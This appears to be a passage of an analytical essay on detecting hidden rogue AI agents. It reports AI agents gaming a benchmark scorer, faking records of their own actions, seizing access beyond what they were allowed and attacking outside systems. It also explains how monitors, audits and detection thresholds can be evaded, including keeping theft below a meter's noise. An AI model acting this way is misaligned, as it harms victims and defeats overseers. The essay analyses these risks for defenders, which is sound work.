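The July accident is the best-documented case of AI agents doing something large without their developer's knowledge. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used an internal software store as a message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

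The technical report by OpenAI shows how many chances there were to notice:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other notes in the software store, then reached the internet | A team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator rights over the store | An alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
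| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | A second alert revealed the takeover, and staff took the store offline |
| July 8–13 | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents |
| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A third alert, and a link to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The agents had been leaving messages for about ten weeks, with an interruption in early July. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16.

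These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week and had earlier crashed a server that OpenAI's researchers relied on. OpenAI's monitors raised alerts, and some of its staff saw the message board, but the people in charge of responding to incidents did not understand how much it mattered. In the terms of the SIS example, the visible fraction was low because nobody connected these signs. An agent can therefore go unnoticed without being careful.

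Some agents did try to hide what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of those they studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7% had faked some entries, all of them small-scale tests. The reasons the agents gave always concerned the benchmark's automated scorer. They had worked out how to produce the flag by cheating, but believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them for it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. According to a heading from the full investigation, cited by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. However, one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description.

 

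This does not prove that the agents had nothing else to hide. Wijk and colleagues covered one week of activity, could not question the model behind about 95% of it, and relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the records. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and commenters on LessWrong objected that such an investigation would fail against AI systems that were conspiring. Wijk and colleagues accept that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace, but argue that they would expect to find cruder attempts leading up to it, and they found only tests. This argument is fair for a group of agents that shared its methods on an open message board, but it would be much weaker for a single careful agent.

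Anthropic's accidents went unnoticed for longer. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which was discovered about seven months later, while staff were collecting records for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

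Claude did not try to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents. Even so, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. When Anthropic later ran the monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because of this reasoning. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

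The January run ended within days at most, but its record went unread for seven months. A rogue agent would have to keep acting, and each action would give someone a new chance to notice. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed transcripts of what their agents did and thought, and still missed a great deal. Nobody would have such transcripts for an agent running on stolen servers. Defenders would have to rely on victims, hosting companies and internet providers, and Hugging Face's quick response suggests that victims can sometimes do better than the developer.

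### What the agents were trying to achieve

Nothing in either company's accidents points to an aim that months of hiding would serve.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Perhaps 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible by the permitted route. Many of the agents had received such tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It blamed recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

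On one view, these agents only did what their training had rewarded. Developers reward models for passing tests, and models can pass some tests by cheating. A model that has learned to cheat will then put great effort into cheating on a test it can't pass honestly. Commenters on LessWrong put much of the blame on ExploitGym for this reason. Anthropic's simulations support this view. Its researchers tested eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face situation, and none carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to exploit flaws in its tests carried it out in 38% of runs.

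Some of the agents' behaviour fits this view less well. Dozens or even hundreds of agents at a time worked on shared projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could help only the others. A few left scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents themselves had stopped running. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do these things. But OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents, so this too may be learned behaviour that carried over to a situation where it wasn't intended. Wijk and colleagues did not have permission to investigate how it arose.

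The project also continued after individual agents had stopped running. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store. This material meant that no agent had to remember anything or plan for months. But the project still depended on OpenAI launching new agents with the same kind of task, and activity fell sharply when a large batch of runs ended on July 12.

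If reward explains the behaviour, that is only partly reassuring. An agent that wants a passing score has no obvious use for a secret fortune, but, as in the reward-tampering argument for patience, it might still hide from anyone able to take its reward away. OpenAI's agents worked to deceive the one observer they thought could give them a failing score. They mostly ignored humans, and it is unclear whether they would have if they had expected humans to step in. There is a small hint in Anthropic's assessment, where Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

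Newer models behave better in Anthropic's tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

### Where the three requirements stand

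AI systems have shown some of the ability to copy and sustain themselves. Capable agents can install openly published models on weakly defended servers when someone tells them to, and the copies can repeat the process. Nobody has shown a small model spreading unaided across household devices, or any agent supporting itself for months.

The condition of staying unnoticed for months is also partly met. Agents have escaped notice because their developers weren't paying attention, but no known agent has kept operating for months while defenders were looking for it. Investigators have not shown that any agent has a lasting aim that would make hiding worthwhile. This lack of evidence counts for less than it does for the other conditions, because investigators have studied only agents that were caught.

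The lack of such an aim weakens the argument that rogue AI would be patient much more than it weakens the argument that rogue AI could grow unnoticed, because selection favors quiet agents regardless of their aims.

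## Working out what a steady incident count proves

Agents have gone unnoticed for weeks without taking much care, and selection can make a population quieter even if none of its members plans to hide. A defender therefore can't assume that the visible fraction of a rogue population stays the same from month to month, and almost everything a flat incident count could show about that population depends on this assumption.

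### One count fits many populations

If each incident is the discovery of one agent, the count is the population multiplied by the visible fraction. An agency that records 100 incidents a month could be facing 1,000 agents and finding 10% of them each month, or facing 32,000 and finding 0.31%. A population growing by a third each month would grow from 1,000 to about 32,000 in a year. If the visible fraction shrank by a quarter each month, the count would stay at 100 throughout, because 4/3 × 3/4 = 1.

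Ecologists have this problem with any animal they sometimes fail to find. *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander*, a study of Texas creeks, warns that a count depends on both how many salamanders there are and how easily people detect them. The researchers still compared counts by assuming that detection was the same on average everywhere they looked, though they note that this assumption often fails for amphibians. *The risks of learning* covers the form of the problem that matters most here, mistaking a trend in detection for a trend in the population.

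Low visibility does little harm to estimates of growth if it is constant. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* points out that a change in abundance changes the expected number of reports at any nonzero probability of detection. An agency that always found 0.31% of agents would see its count double when the population doubled. But if the visible fraction falls while the population grows, the count can hide the growth.

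*Repeatability of wildlife surveys for estimating abundance* splits the visible fraction of an animal population into two parts, and the same split helps here. An animal has to be available to the survey, and then the observer has to detect it. If half of all rogue agents do something in a given month that a monitor could pick up, and the monitor catches a fifth of those, the visible fraction is 10%. An agent can lower the first number by staying idle, while defenders mostly influence the second. So if the agency doubles its detection rate and the count stays at 100, either the population has halved or the agents have become half as active.

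Chance can also hide a trend. If incidents occur independently and average 100 a month, the monthly count will typically vary by about 10 either way. With twelve such counts, an agency can't distinguish a level trend from one that rises or falls by up to about a fifth over the year. Investigators may also have mistaken human criminals using AI tools for rogue agents. Suppose they did so in 80 of the 100 incidents. If the number of real rogue agents then doubles, the count rises only from 100 to 120, which could easily be mistaken for chance.

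### Balance, hiding and a full in-tray

A steady incident count can mean that the number of rogue agents is steady. If the population is at an equilibrium like the one in the SIS model, the count stays level as long as defenders' tools and the agents' habits don't change.

A steady incident count can mean that the population is growing while the visible fraction falls, but the two changes would have to cancel almost exactly. If the population grows by a third each month and the visible fraction falls by 20% a month instead of 25%, the count more than doubles in a year. If the visible fraction falls by 30% a month, the count drops to about 44% of its starting level over the same period. A population that hid itself by gradually reducing its activity would need either luck or a good idea of what defenders were recording to keep the count steady.

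But this objection assumes that every agent is equally visible. Suppose instead that 1,000 careless agents produce all 100 incidents and their number stays constant, while a separate group of quiet agents grows from nothing to 31,000 and produces none. The visible fraction then falls from 10% to 0.31% without anyone adjusting it. This is a much more plausible way for hidden growth to leave a flat count, and it requires only that the quiet agents cause almost no incidents.

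Finally, defenders may be able to process only so many cases. If an agency has ten analysts and each can confirm ten incidents a month, the monthly count can't exceed 100, however many rogue agents there are. The visible fraction still falls as the population grows, but the cause is the defenders' limited capacity, which benefits even agents that make no effort to hide.

A limit of this kind should be easy to check for, since unprocessed alerts pile up. It also leaves a trace in the count itself. With independent incidents averaging 100 a month, the best and worst months of a year should differ by about 33. An agency whose twelve counts all lie between 97 and 102 is probably looking at the speed of its own analysts. (Real incidents tend to come in clusters, which makes so smooth a record even more suspicious.)

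### What one flat year is worth

How much a flat incident count should change a defender's mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the flat count is under one explanation than under another. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, the odds after seeing the count equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the Bayes factor.

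Suppose a defender starts the year thinking there is a 10% chance that the rogue population is growing and a 90% chance that it is in balance. If the count then turns out flat, any growth must have been hidden growth. The defender also needs three likelihoods, and these are invented:

- If the population is in balance, the chance of a flat year is 0.9. It isn't 1, because new tools or a bad month could disturb the count.
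- If the growing agents are capable of hiding, the chance is 0.6. They will often succeed, but they may slip up or misjudge what defenders can see.
- If the growing agents are clumsy, the chance is 0.02, since growth on this scale would normally show.

Of 1,000 hypothetical defenders in this position, 900 face a population in balance, and 810 of those see a flat year. The other 100 face a growing population, and if all growing agents are capable, 60 of these defenders also see a flat year. So 60 of the 870 defenders with a flat count, or 6.9%, face a growing population.

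| Growing agents are | Chance of a flat year if growing | Bayes factor in favour of balance | Chance of growth after a flat year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capable of hiding | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.9% |
| Half capable, half clumsy | 0.31 | 2.9 | 3.7% |
| All clumsy | 0.02 | 45 | 0.25% |

After a year of identical incident counts, the defender in the top row has learned very little, while the defender in the bottom row has nearly settled the question. They differ only in what they believe AI agents can do.

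In the middle row, 31 of the 1,000 defenders have a flat count and a growing population, and 30 of those populations are made up of capable hiders. A year with a flat count cuts the chance of a growing population of clumsy agents from 5% to about 0.1%, but of capable ones only from 5% to 3.6%. A flat count therefore mostly rules out the growing populations a defender would have noticed anyway.

These results are sensitive to the likelihoods, especially the 0.6. If capable agents could keep the count flat 90% of the time, a flat year would be as likely under growth as under balance and would carry no information. The figure for clumsy agents is reliable only if the count can rise. If there is a 10% chance that the agency has reached the limit of what its analysts can process, clumsy growth produces a flat year about 12% of the time instead of 2%, and the chance of growth given a flat year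 is 1.4% instead of 0.25%. Checking for a backlog is one of the easiest ways to make a flat count more informative.

The starting probability matters even more. If the agents are capable, a year of steady incident counts lowers a starting probability of 1% to about 0.7%, and one of 50% to 40%. Two people who disagreed before the year began will therefore still disagree after it, without either making a mistake.

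### Why a second flat year adds less

A second flat year adds less evidence than the first. If the same likelihoods apply again in the half-and-half case, 729 of the 810 defenders with a population in balance see another flat year. So do 18 of the 30 facing capable hiders, but the one facing clumsy agents almost certainly doesn't. The chance of growth falls from 3.7% to 2.4%. The first year removed 69 of the 100 growing populations, including almost all the clumsy agents, so the second removes only 13 of the remaining 31.

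Even this overstates the evidence from a second flat year, because it treats the two years as independent. The 0.6 figure partly reflects doubt about whether capable agents can keep a count flat for a year at all. Agents that have just done so have shown that they can, and will probably manage it again. If their chance of a second flat year is 0.9, that year lowers the probability of growth only from 3.7% to 3.6%.

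*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary Roman pot to show a more general limit on what repetition can prove. The pot is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element, where a positive result indicates Britain, is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots are contaminated because their workshops added the element to the clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row, then falls to about 62% after twenty, because a run that long is more likely to come from a contaminated pot, and contaminated pots are as likely to be Italian as British.

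A monitor that would report a flat count whatever the population did is like the contaminated pot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agency's monitor is stuck like this. Then a flat count has at least a 5% chance of occurring even under rapid, clumsy growth, so it is at most 20 times as likely under balance. A defender who initially put the probability of such growth at 10% can't get below about 0.55% by watching the count, however long it stays flat. Eventually the estimate should start to rise back towards 10%, because a real population in balance would have an occasional bad year, which a stuck monitor would never report.

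However, a long flat record is good evidence against fast hidden growth, and the second flat year is stronger evidence than the first. A population that multiplied 32-fold every year would go from 1,000 agents to about a million in two years, and its visible fraction would have to fall to 0.01% to keep the count at 100. Somebody would surely find one of a million agents by chance. A flat record is rather poor evidence against slow hidden growth, because a population that doubled once a year would only need its visible fraction to halve each year.

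### A theory that expects calm

One objection is that there seems to be no possible evidence against the theory, because a flat incident count fits hidden growth and a rising count would fit growth too.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They criticise the claim that AI systems have alien motives behind friendly behaviour. They don't discuss rogue populations, but the same argument applies. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Both explanations fit the cookies, so the cookies don't support the poisoning theory, which is implausible without specific evidence that the colleague wants to kill. Barnett and his co-authors add that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions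 only about future superintelligent systems and none that people can test on earlier ones.

This reasoning has an ugly precedent. In February 1942, while the US government was deciding to intern Japanese Americans, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, told a committee that there had been no sabotage in the state since the war began. In his testimony, which the website Digital History reprints as *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942), he called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and predicted an attack timed like Pearl Harbor. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), Warren dismissed the fact that neither the FBI nor the military had found any evidence of sabotage.

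Warren was right that calm is evidence for a disciplined enemy over an undisciplined one, which is probably why his reasoning sounded persuasive. Suppose that an organised plot, a few disorganised saboteurs and no saboteurs at all seem equally likely at first. Disorganised saboteurs would have done something by now, while organised ones would wait. After months of calm, the probability of an organised plot therefore rises from a third to a half. But the probability of no saboteurs rises by just as much, which Warren missed, and the total probability of any threat falls from two-thirds to a half.

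The same thing can happen with rogue agents. A defender who began the year fearing mainly clumsy growth could reasonably end it more worried about patient agents, but not more confident that the population is growing. A flat count is more likely under balance (0.9) than under any kind of growth (0.6 at best), so it is always at least slight evidence against growth.

This follows from the rule that gives *Conservation of Expected Evidence* its title. If one observation would raise a probability, its opposite must lower it, and the possible changes, weighted by their likelihood, must average to zero. Anyone who would be alarmed by a rising count therefore has to be a little reassured by a flat one. The essay retells the complaint of Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 about witch trials that broke this rule by treating both a prisoner's fear and its absence as proof of guilt. The half-and-half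 example obeys it. For the 841 of 1,000 defenders who see a flat year, the probability of growth falls to 3.7%. For the other 159, whose count changes, it rises to 43%. The weighted average is 10%, the probability they started with.

Barnett and his co-authors are right that a steady incident count can't support a theory of hidden growth, so the 10% starting probability has to rest on other evidence. There is some specific evidence for rogue agents, unlike for the office poisoner with the cookies. Models have copied themselves onto weakly defended servers in tests, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company for days before OpenAI realised they were responsible. There is no comparable evidence of an agent with a lasting aim that hiding would serve. Overall, the evidence justifies a starting probability well above the one for the poisoner, but it doesn't determine a number,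 and 10% is only an illustration.

Supporters of the theory should also list the findings that would make them give it up, preferably before anyone looks at the evidence. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, did this for the related question of whether AIs will scheme, meaning secretly plot against their creators, for instance by pretending to share their goals. Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, and set out how much later evidence should be expected to change that estimate.

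People do revise their views when nothing happens. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a change of mind prompted by the absence of any trace of scheming in the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 in ordinary training. This absence is evidence because these models have plenty of room to plan in writing, so a scheming one would quite possibly have left traces. It would be much weaker evidence if it came from a channel that the agent had no need to use.

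For rogue populations, evidence against hidden growth might include a new kind of detector finding no more agents than the old ones did, or captured agents whose records show no contact with unknown copies. Suppose a one-off search would turn up a surprising number of agents 80% of the time if there was hidden growth, and 5% of the time if there wasn't. If it turns up nothing surprising, the 3.7% probability of hidden growth falls to about 0.8%. If it does turn up a surprising number, the probability rises to about 38%. A defender would learn more from one such search than from the first flat year.

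### EleutherAI's model of monitoring and evasion

The likelihoods in these examples have to be invented because no data exist on a real rogue population. The closest public attempt to derive such figures from a worked-out mechanism is a mathematical model that EleutherAI, an AI research group, published in 2026. It covers AI systems that help build the next generation of AI inside companies, not escaped agents. Its central equation, also used here, sets the misbehaviour that monitors record equal to the true amount multiplied by the share they can observe.

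The model divides AI labour, the work AI systems do to build their successors, into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee the next generation and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour makes successors harder to oversee or correct, and those successors tend to do the same. EleutherAI applies these labels to tasks, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools. In the central version, 5% of AI labour starts out uncooperative. The model also includes a fixed amount of human labour, which matters less as AI labour grows.

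New uncooperative labour has two sources. One is leakage, the uncooperative behaviour that well-meaning developers and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, through oversights or poor understanding. EleutherAI puts it at 6.2% of what they produce. The other is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more of itself. Monitoring then allows developers to fix part of the total, which leaves

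F_u = (1 − O_fix)(L + k q_u)

Here F_u is the new uncooperative labour that survives, O_fix is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both observed and fixed, L is leakage, q_u is the current uncooperative share, and k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour. The central value of k is 1, which means the two reproduce equally well. The uncooperative share then moves towards F_u/F, where F is all new labour.

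Suppose AI systems do all the work, 10% of it uncooperative, and developers fix 28% of misbehaviour, which is EleutherAI's estimate for today. For every 100 units of labour, the 90 cooperative units produce 5.6 new uncooperative units and the 10 uncooperative units produce another 10, making 15.6. Developers' fixes remove 4.4 of these and leave 11.2. Developers correct some of the removed work, which becomes cooperative, but discard most of it, so the total new labour comes to about 97 units. The uncooperative share of new labour is therefore 11.6%, and the uncooperative share of the whole pool gradually rises from 10%.

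The visible fraction changes as well, because it depends on a contest between monitoring and evasion:

O_obs = M / (M + E)

M is the stock of monitoring methods that humans and cooperative AI have built up. E is the accumulated difficulty of observing misbehaviour. It grows partly because uncooperative AI works on ways to evade monitors, and partly because AI systems become larger and stranger even when nobody is hiding anything. EleutherAI starts O_obs at 50% and O_fix lower, because developers have not yet fixed everything they have observed. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than by the calendar, so faster AI progress moves it along the same path more quickly.

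With the central values, the projected uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI calls a path high-risk if the share exceeds 10%, which happens here when AI labour is about ten times human labour. At the pace EleutherAI assumes, that would be about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour.

When the true rate of misbehaviour reaches 25% of tasks, the model's equations put the observed share at about a third, so monitors would record misbehaviour in about 8% of tasks, up from 2.5% at the start. True misbehaviour would have grown fivefold and recorded misbehaviour a little more than threefold. Evasion hides some of the growth, but not nearly enough to keep the count flat. New evasion methods add only a little to the existing difficulties, and an uncooperative system has to be operating before it can develop any. This somewhat supports the view that steady growth usually shows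 up in a count, at least where monitors have good access to begin with.

### How much the observed rate gives away

EleutherAI then asked how well someone could tell a good path from a bad one by watching the recorded rate. It ran the model about 900 times with seven uncertain inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. In 35% of these sampled worlds the uncooperative share ended up below the 10% line. The test was whether recorded misbehaviour was above or below today's level at a given stage:

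| When the reading is taken | Worlds that end well if the rate is no higher than today's | Worlds that end well if it is higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

Going from 35% to 60% is a Bayes factor of about 2.8, close to the 2.9 for a flat year in the half-and-half example. The later reading is much stronger evidence, with a factor of about 7, but by then AI systems do most of the work and a defender has less time to act on it. These percentages also imply that only about a fifth of worlds have a reassuring reading when AI labour equals human labour, and that about two-thirds of the worlds that end well lack one. A rise from today's level at that stage is therefore only mild evidence of a bad path.

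Watching the rate for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity. For every good path in the sample, there was a bad one whose recorded misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. EleutherAI concludes that a clean record "never certifies safety". Two points is a wide margin when the rate today is about 2.5%, and a more precise measurement might separate some of these pairs, but the finding still weakens any attempt to prove safety from a trend. The rate is more reliable as evidence of danger than of safety, since about a third of the sampled worlds differed from every good path by more than one percentage point by the time AI labour equalled human labour.

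A sudden change is harder to hide than a gradual one. If a large amount of uncooperative labour appears at once, monitors still catch their usual share of it, so the recorded rate rises until evasion methods improve enough to offset the increase. For example, if only 10% of misbehaviour is visible, a jump in the true rate from 5% to 25% would raise the recorded rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. The recorded rate would return to 0.5% only if the visible share then fell to 2%. EleutherAI reproduced this temporary rise by adding to its model the abrupt change that *AI 2027* describes, in which one generation of AI is far less cooperative than the last.

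For comparison, EleutherAI constructed a smooth path to the same disastrous end with no obvious rise in incidents. That path required 40% of AI labour to be uncooperative already and monitors to see about 7% of it. EleutherAI considers such low visibility implausible for AI developers today and offers the path only as an illustration.

A temporary rise or dip in an incident count is worth investigating before anyone records the year as flat. In the earlier example of selection, where quiet agents slowly displaced loud ones, the count fell from 100 to about 80 and then recovered. But a rogue agent might not cause a temporary rise. In EleutherAI's model, evasion lags behind because uncooperative systems have to develop it while operating, whereas an escaped agent could already have the necessary skills from training.

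David Johnston, the model's main author, thinks patient agents are a particularly difficult case. In the companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston argues that seeing only 10% of misbehaviour is enough to follow the trend if that 10% is representative. Systems that behave well almost all the time while waiting for a rare, valuable opportunity would make the sample unrepresentative. Johnston answers that the well-behaved majority of AI systems would probably discover the same methods of spreading first and could then guard against them. That is reasonable inside a company where cooperative systems do 95% of the work, but defenders of the open internet have no such advantage over an agent on a rented server in another country.

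A commenter on Johnston's post pointed out that a rising number of detections means little unless the detector's false positive rate has stayed the same. The model has no false positives. It also assumes the cooperative side never runs out of capacity to deal with what it finds, so it can't produce a flat count caused by overworked analysts.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* responds to the worry that hiding would leave nothing to see until it was too late by arguing that imperfect hiding still gives away some information. Observers can also re-audit old models with new tools. EleutherAI argues that deception would distort the record of observed misbehaviour first, and would have much more trouble changing the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. The argument is sound, but the amount of information may be very small, as the Bayes factor of 1.5 for capable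 hiders illustrates.

Johnston doesn't put much weight on the model's outputs as predictions, and its inputs are uncertain. EleutherAI estimates that monitors observe 30% to 90% of misbehaviour, based on artificial monitoring tests and figures on how often companies detect their own security breaches. The model also assumes that evasion has a twofold advantage over monitoring, though EleutherAI admits it has no strong reason for choosing two. Most importantly, the model treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it could propagate itself, although Johnston puts the amount that currently does so at "almost none". If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. However, a rise of just 3–4% in how well uncooperative labour reproduces leads to full takeover in the model.

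Nearly every input would have to change for escaped agents. Leakage would become escapes from laboratories and careless users, self-propagation would become copying between servers, and fixing would become removal. Visibility would differ most. A developer can read its own models' transcripts and test them at any time, yet EleutherAI's central guess is that the developer observes half of what they do wrong. Nobody has that kind of access to an agent running on stolen or rented machines. Because visibility would start lower, the reassuring readings in EleutherAI's table would probably be less useful to the agency counting attacks than to an AI company auditing its own systems.

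## Estimating how much could accumulate below a detection limit

A rogue agent that never attacks anyone still needs computing power and money, and companies already meter both. So even a defender who can't tell whether a hidden population exists can estimate how much it could take before someone would notice from the metering.

A meter with any error cannot show that nothing is missing. At best, we can know how likely it is to detect a loss above a certain size. For example, a loss of 3,000 units might have an even chance of raising an alarm within a month.

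### Single months and running totals

In this example, which uses invented figures, a group of cloud companies supplies 100,000 accelerator-months of computing each month. (An accelerator-month is one AI chip running for a month.) Auditors compare the computing the machines delivered with the computing customers paid for. If nobody is stealing, the difference should be zero, but random measurement errors typically push it about 1,000 accelerator-months up or down. The auditors investigate whenever the computing delivered exceeds the computing paid for by more than 3,000 accelerator-months, three times the typical error.

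Now a rogue agent starts taking 500 accelerator-months a month. That is 500 chips running continuously, with more than twelve times the computing power Anthropic estimated for a botnet of two million household devices. The alarm goes off in any one month only if random error adds at least another 2,500 accelerator-months to the total, which has a 0.6% chance. Over a year, the chance of an alarm is about 7%.

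Lowering the alarm level to 2,000 would raise the auditors' chance of catching the agent within a year to 56%. But it would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no agent from 1.6% to 24%. An agency that dealt with dozens of such groups would soon get used to ignoring alarms.

Adding up the months works better. Random errors partly cancel, so the error of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of months, while the amount of stolen computing grows in proportion to the number of months. After 36 months the agent has taken 18,000 accelerator-months, and the error of the sum is 1,000 × √36, or 6,000. If the auditors again set the alarm at three times the error, or 18,000, they have an even chance of catching the agent. Testing each month separately over the same period would catch it only 20% of the time.

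This works only if each month's error is independent of the others and the auditors know what the difference should be when nobody is stealing. If the meter always reads slightly low, each additional month adds the same error to the total. The last column of the table assumes that the meter may have a constant bias, typically about 500 a month in either direction, and that the auditors raise their alarm level to allow for it.

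| Months added up | Total taken | Error of the sum, if independent | Chance of an alarm | Chance if the meter may also be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6,000 | 3,460 | 10% | 2% |
| 24 | 12,000 | 4,900 | 29% | 2% |
| 36 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 60 | 30,000 | 7,750 | 81% | 2% |

A bias of 500 is only half a percent of the computing supplied, but it makes the running total almost useless for detecting this agent, no matter how long the auditors wait.

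Running totals are also poor at catching a sudden theft. If the agent took 6,000 accelerator-months in a single month, the monthly test would almost certainly catch it, while a test of the year's total would have only a 10% chance. Auditors therefore need both tests.

### The square-root law

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If σ is the monthly error and n is the number of months, the total that has an even chance of setting off the cumulative alarm is

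H = 3σ√n

If σ is 1,000, this limit is 3,000 after one month, 18,000 after 36 months and 36,000 after 144. An agent that wanted to stay near the limit for 12 years could take only 250 a month on average, half as much as one that planned for three years. If the auditors' estimate of the monthly baseline is uncertain by b, the limit becomes 3√(nσ² + n²b²). The second term eventually dominates, and the amount that could stay hidden then grows in proportion to time. With b at 500, the agent could take about 219,000 over the 144 months instead of 36,000.

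Radio engineers have proved a much stronger version of the square-root result, one that holds against any test an observer might use. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit to Bob without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Both Bob and Willie receive her signal mixed with random noise. Alice requires that Willie's chance of a false alarm and his chance of missing a real transmission add up to at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. Guessing gives a total of exactly 1, so Willie can do hardly any better than guess.

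The theorem is that Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √n undetected in n uses of the channel. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie is certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message without errors. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains why. If σ² is the noise power in one use, the total noise power Willie receives averages nσ² and normally stays within a multiple of σ²√n of that average. Alice's total power has to fit inside this variation, so she couldn't hide anything if Willie's channel had no noise.

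Alice can still transmit covertly when Willie, the warden, has more information. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) assumes that he knows the timing, the noise and the calibration of the equipment. To a first approximation, Alice's permitted power per channel use is then 2σ²√(δ/n), where δ sets the risk of detection she accepts. Her total over n uses is 2σ²√(δn), which still grows with the square root of n.

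According to a later paper, *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016), Alice can transmit at a steady rate with a low probability of detection if Willie doesn't know how much noise to expect. Her hidden total then grows in proportion to time. But that rate falls towards zero as the risk of detection she will accept approaches zero, so an extremely cautious sender gains little from Willie's uncertainty.

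The kind of uncertainty matters too. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that an unknown but constant noise level doesn't help Alice much, because Willie can measure it during quiet periods. If a jammer keeps changing its power at random, Willie can't use measurements from other times to work out the noise level when Alice might be sending, and Alice can again send at a steady rate.

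Auditors could also calibrate their meters during a quiet period, but they would have to be sure that no agent was active then. If an agent was already taking 500 a month, its use would become part of the baseline, and the auditors would detect only what it took beyond that. Running a job of known size through the meter is safer, because it reveals errors in the meter whether or not an agent is present.

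The square root comes from the statistics of telling a small signal from noise, which aren't specific to radio, so it should also apply to computing, electricity or money. Three differences limit its use for rogue agents.

An agent may be able to replace ordinary activity instead of adding to it. Bash and colleagues note that hiding becomes much easier if Alice, the sender, can replace the noise that Willie, the observer, monitors, or if Willie permits her to send ordinary messages. A rogue agent that rents chips under a false name and pays its bills is like a sender with permission. Its use counts as both computing delivered and computing paid for, so the difference between the two stays at zero. The audit therefore limits how much computing an agent can steal, but not how much it can buy.

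Second, an agent can spread its activity over many groups that monitor separately. Suppose it takes 500 accelerator-months a month from each of 100 groups like the one in the example. Each group has a 0.6% chance of an alarm in a given month, and a group that got one could reasonably dismiss it as chance. If the groups pooled their figures, the total monthly take would be 50,000, with an error of 10,000, and an alarm set at 30,000 would have a 98% chance of catching it in the first month. Sharing data helps far more here than modestly improving any one meter.

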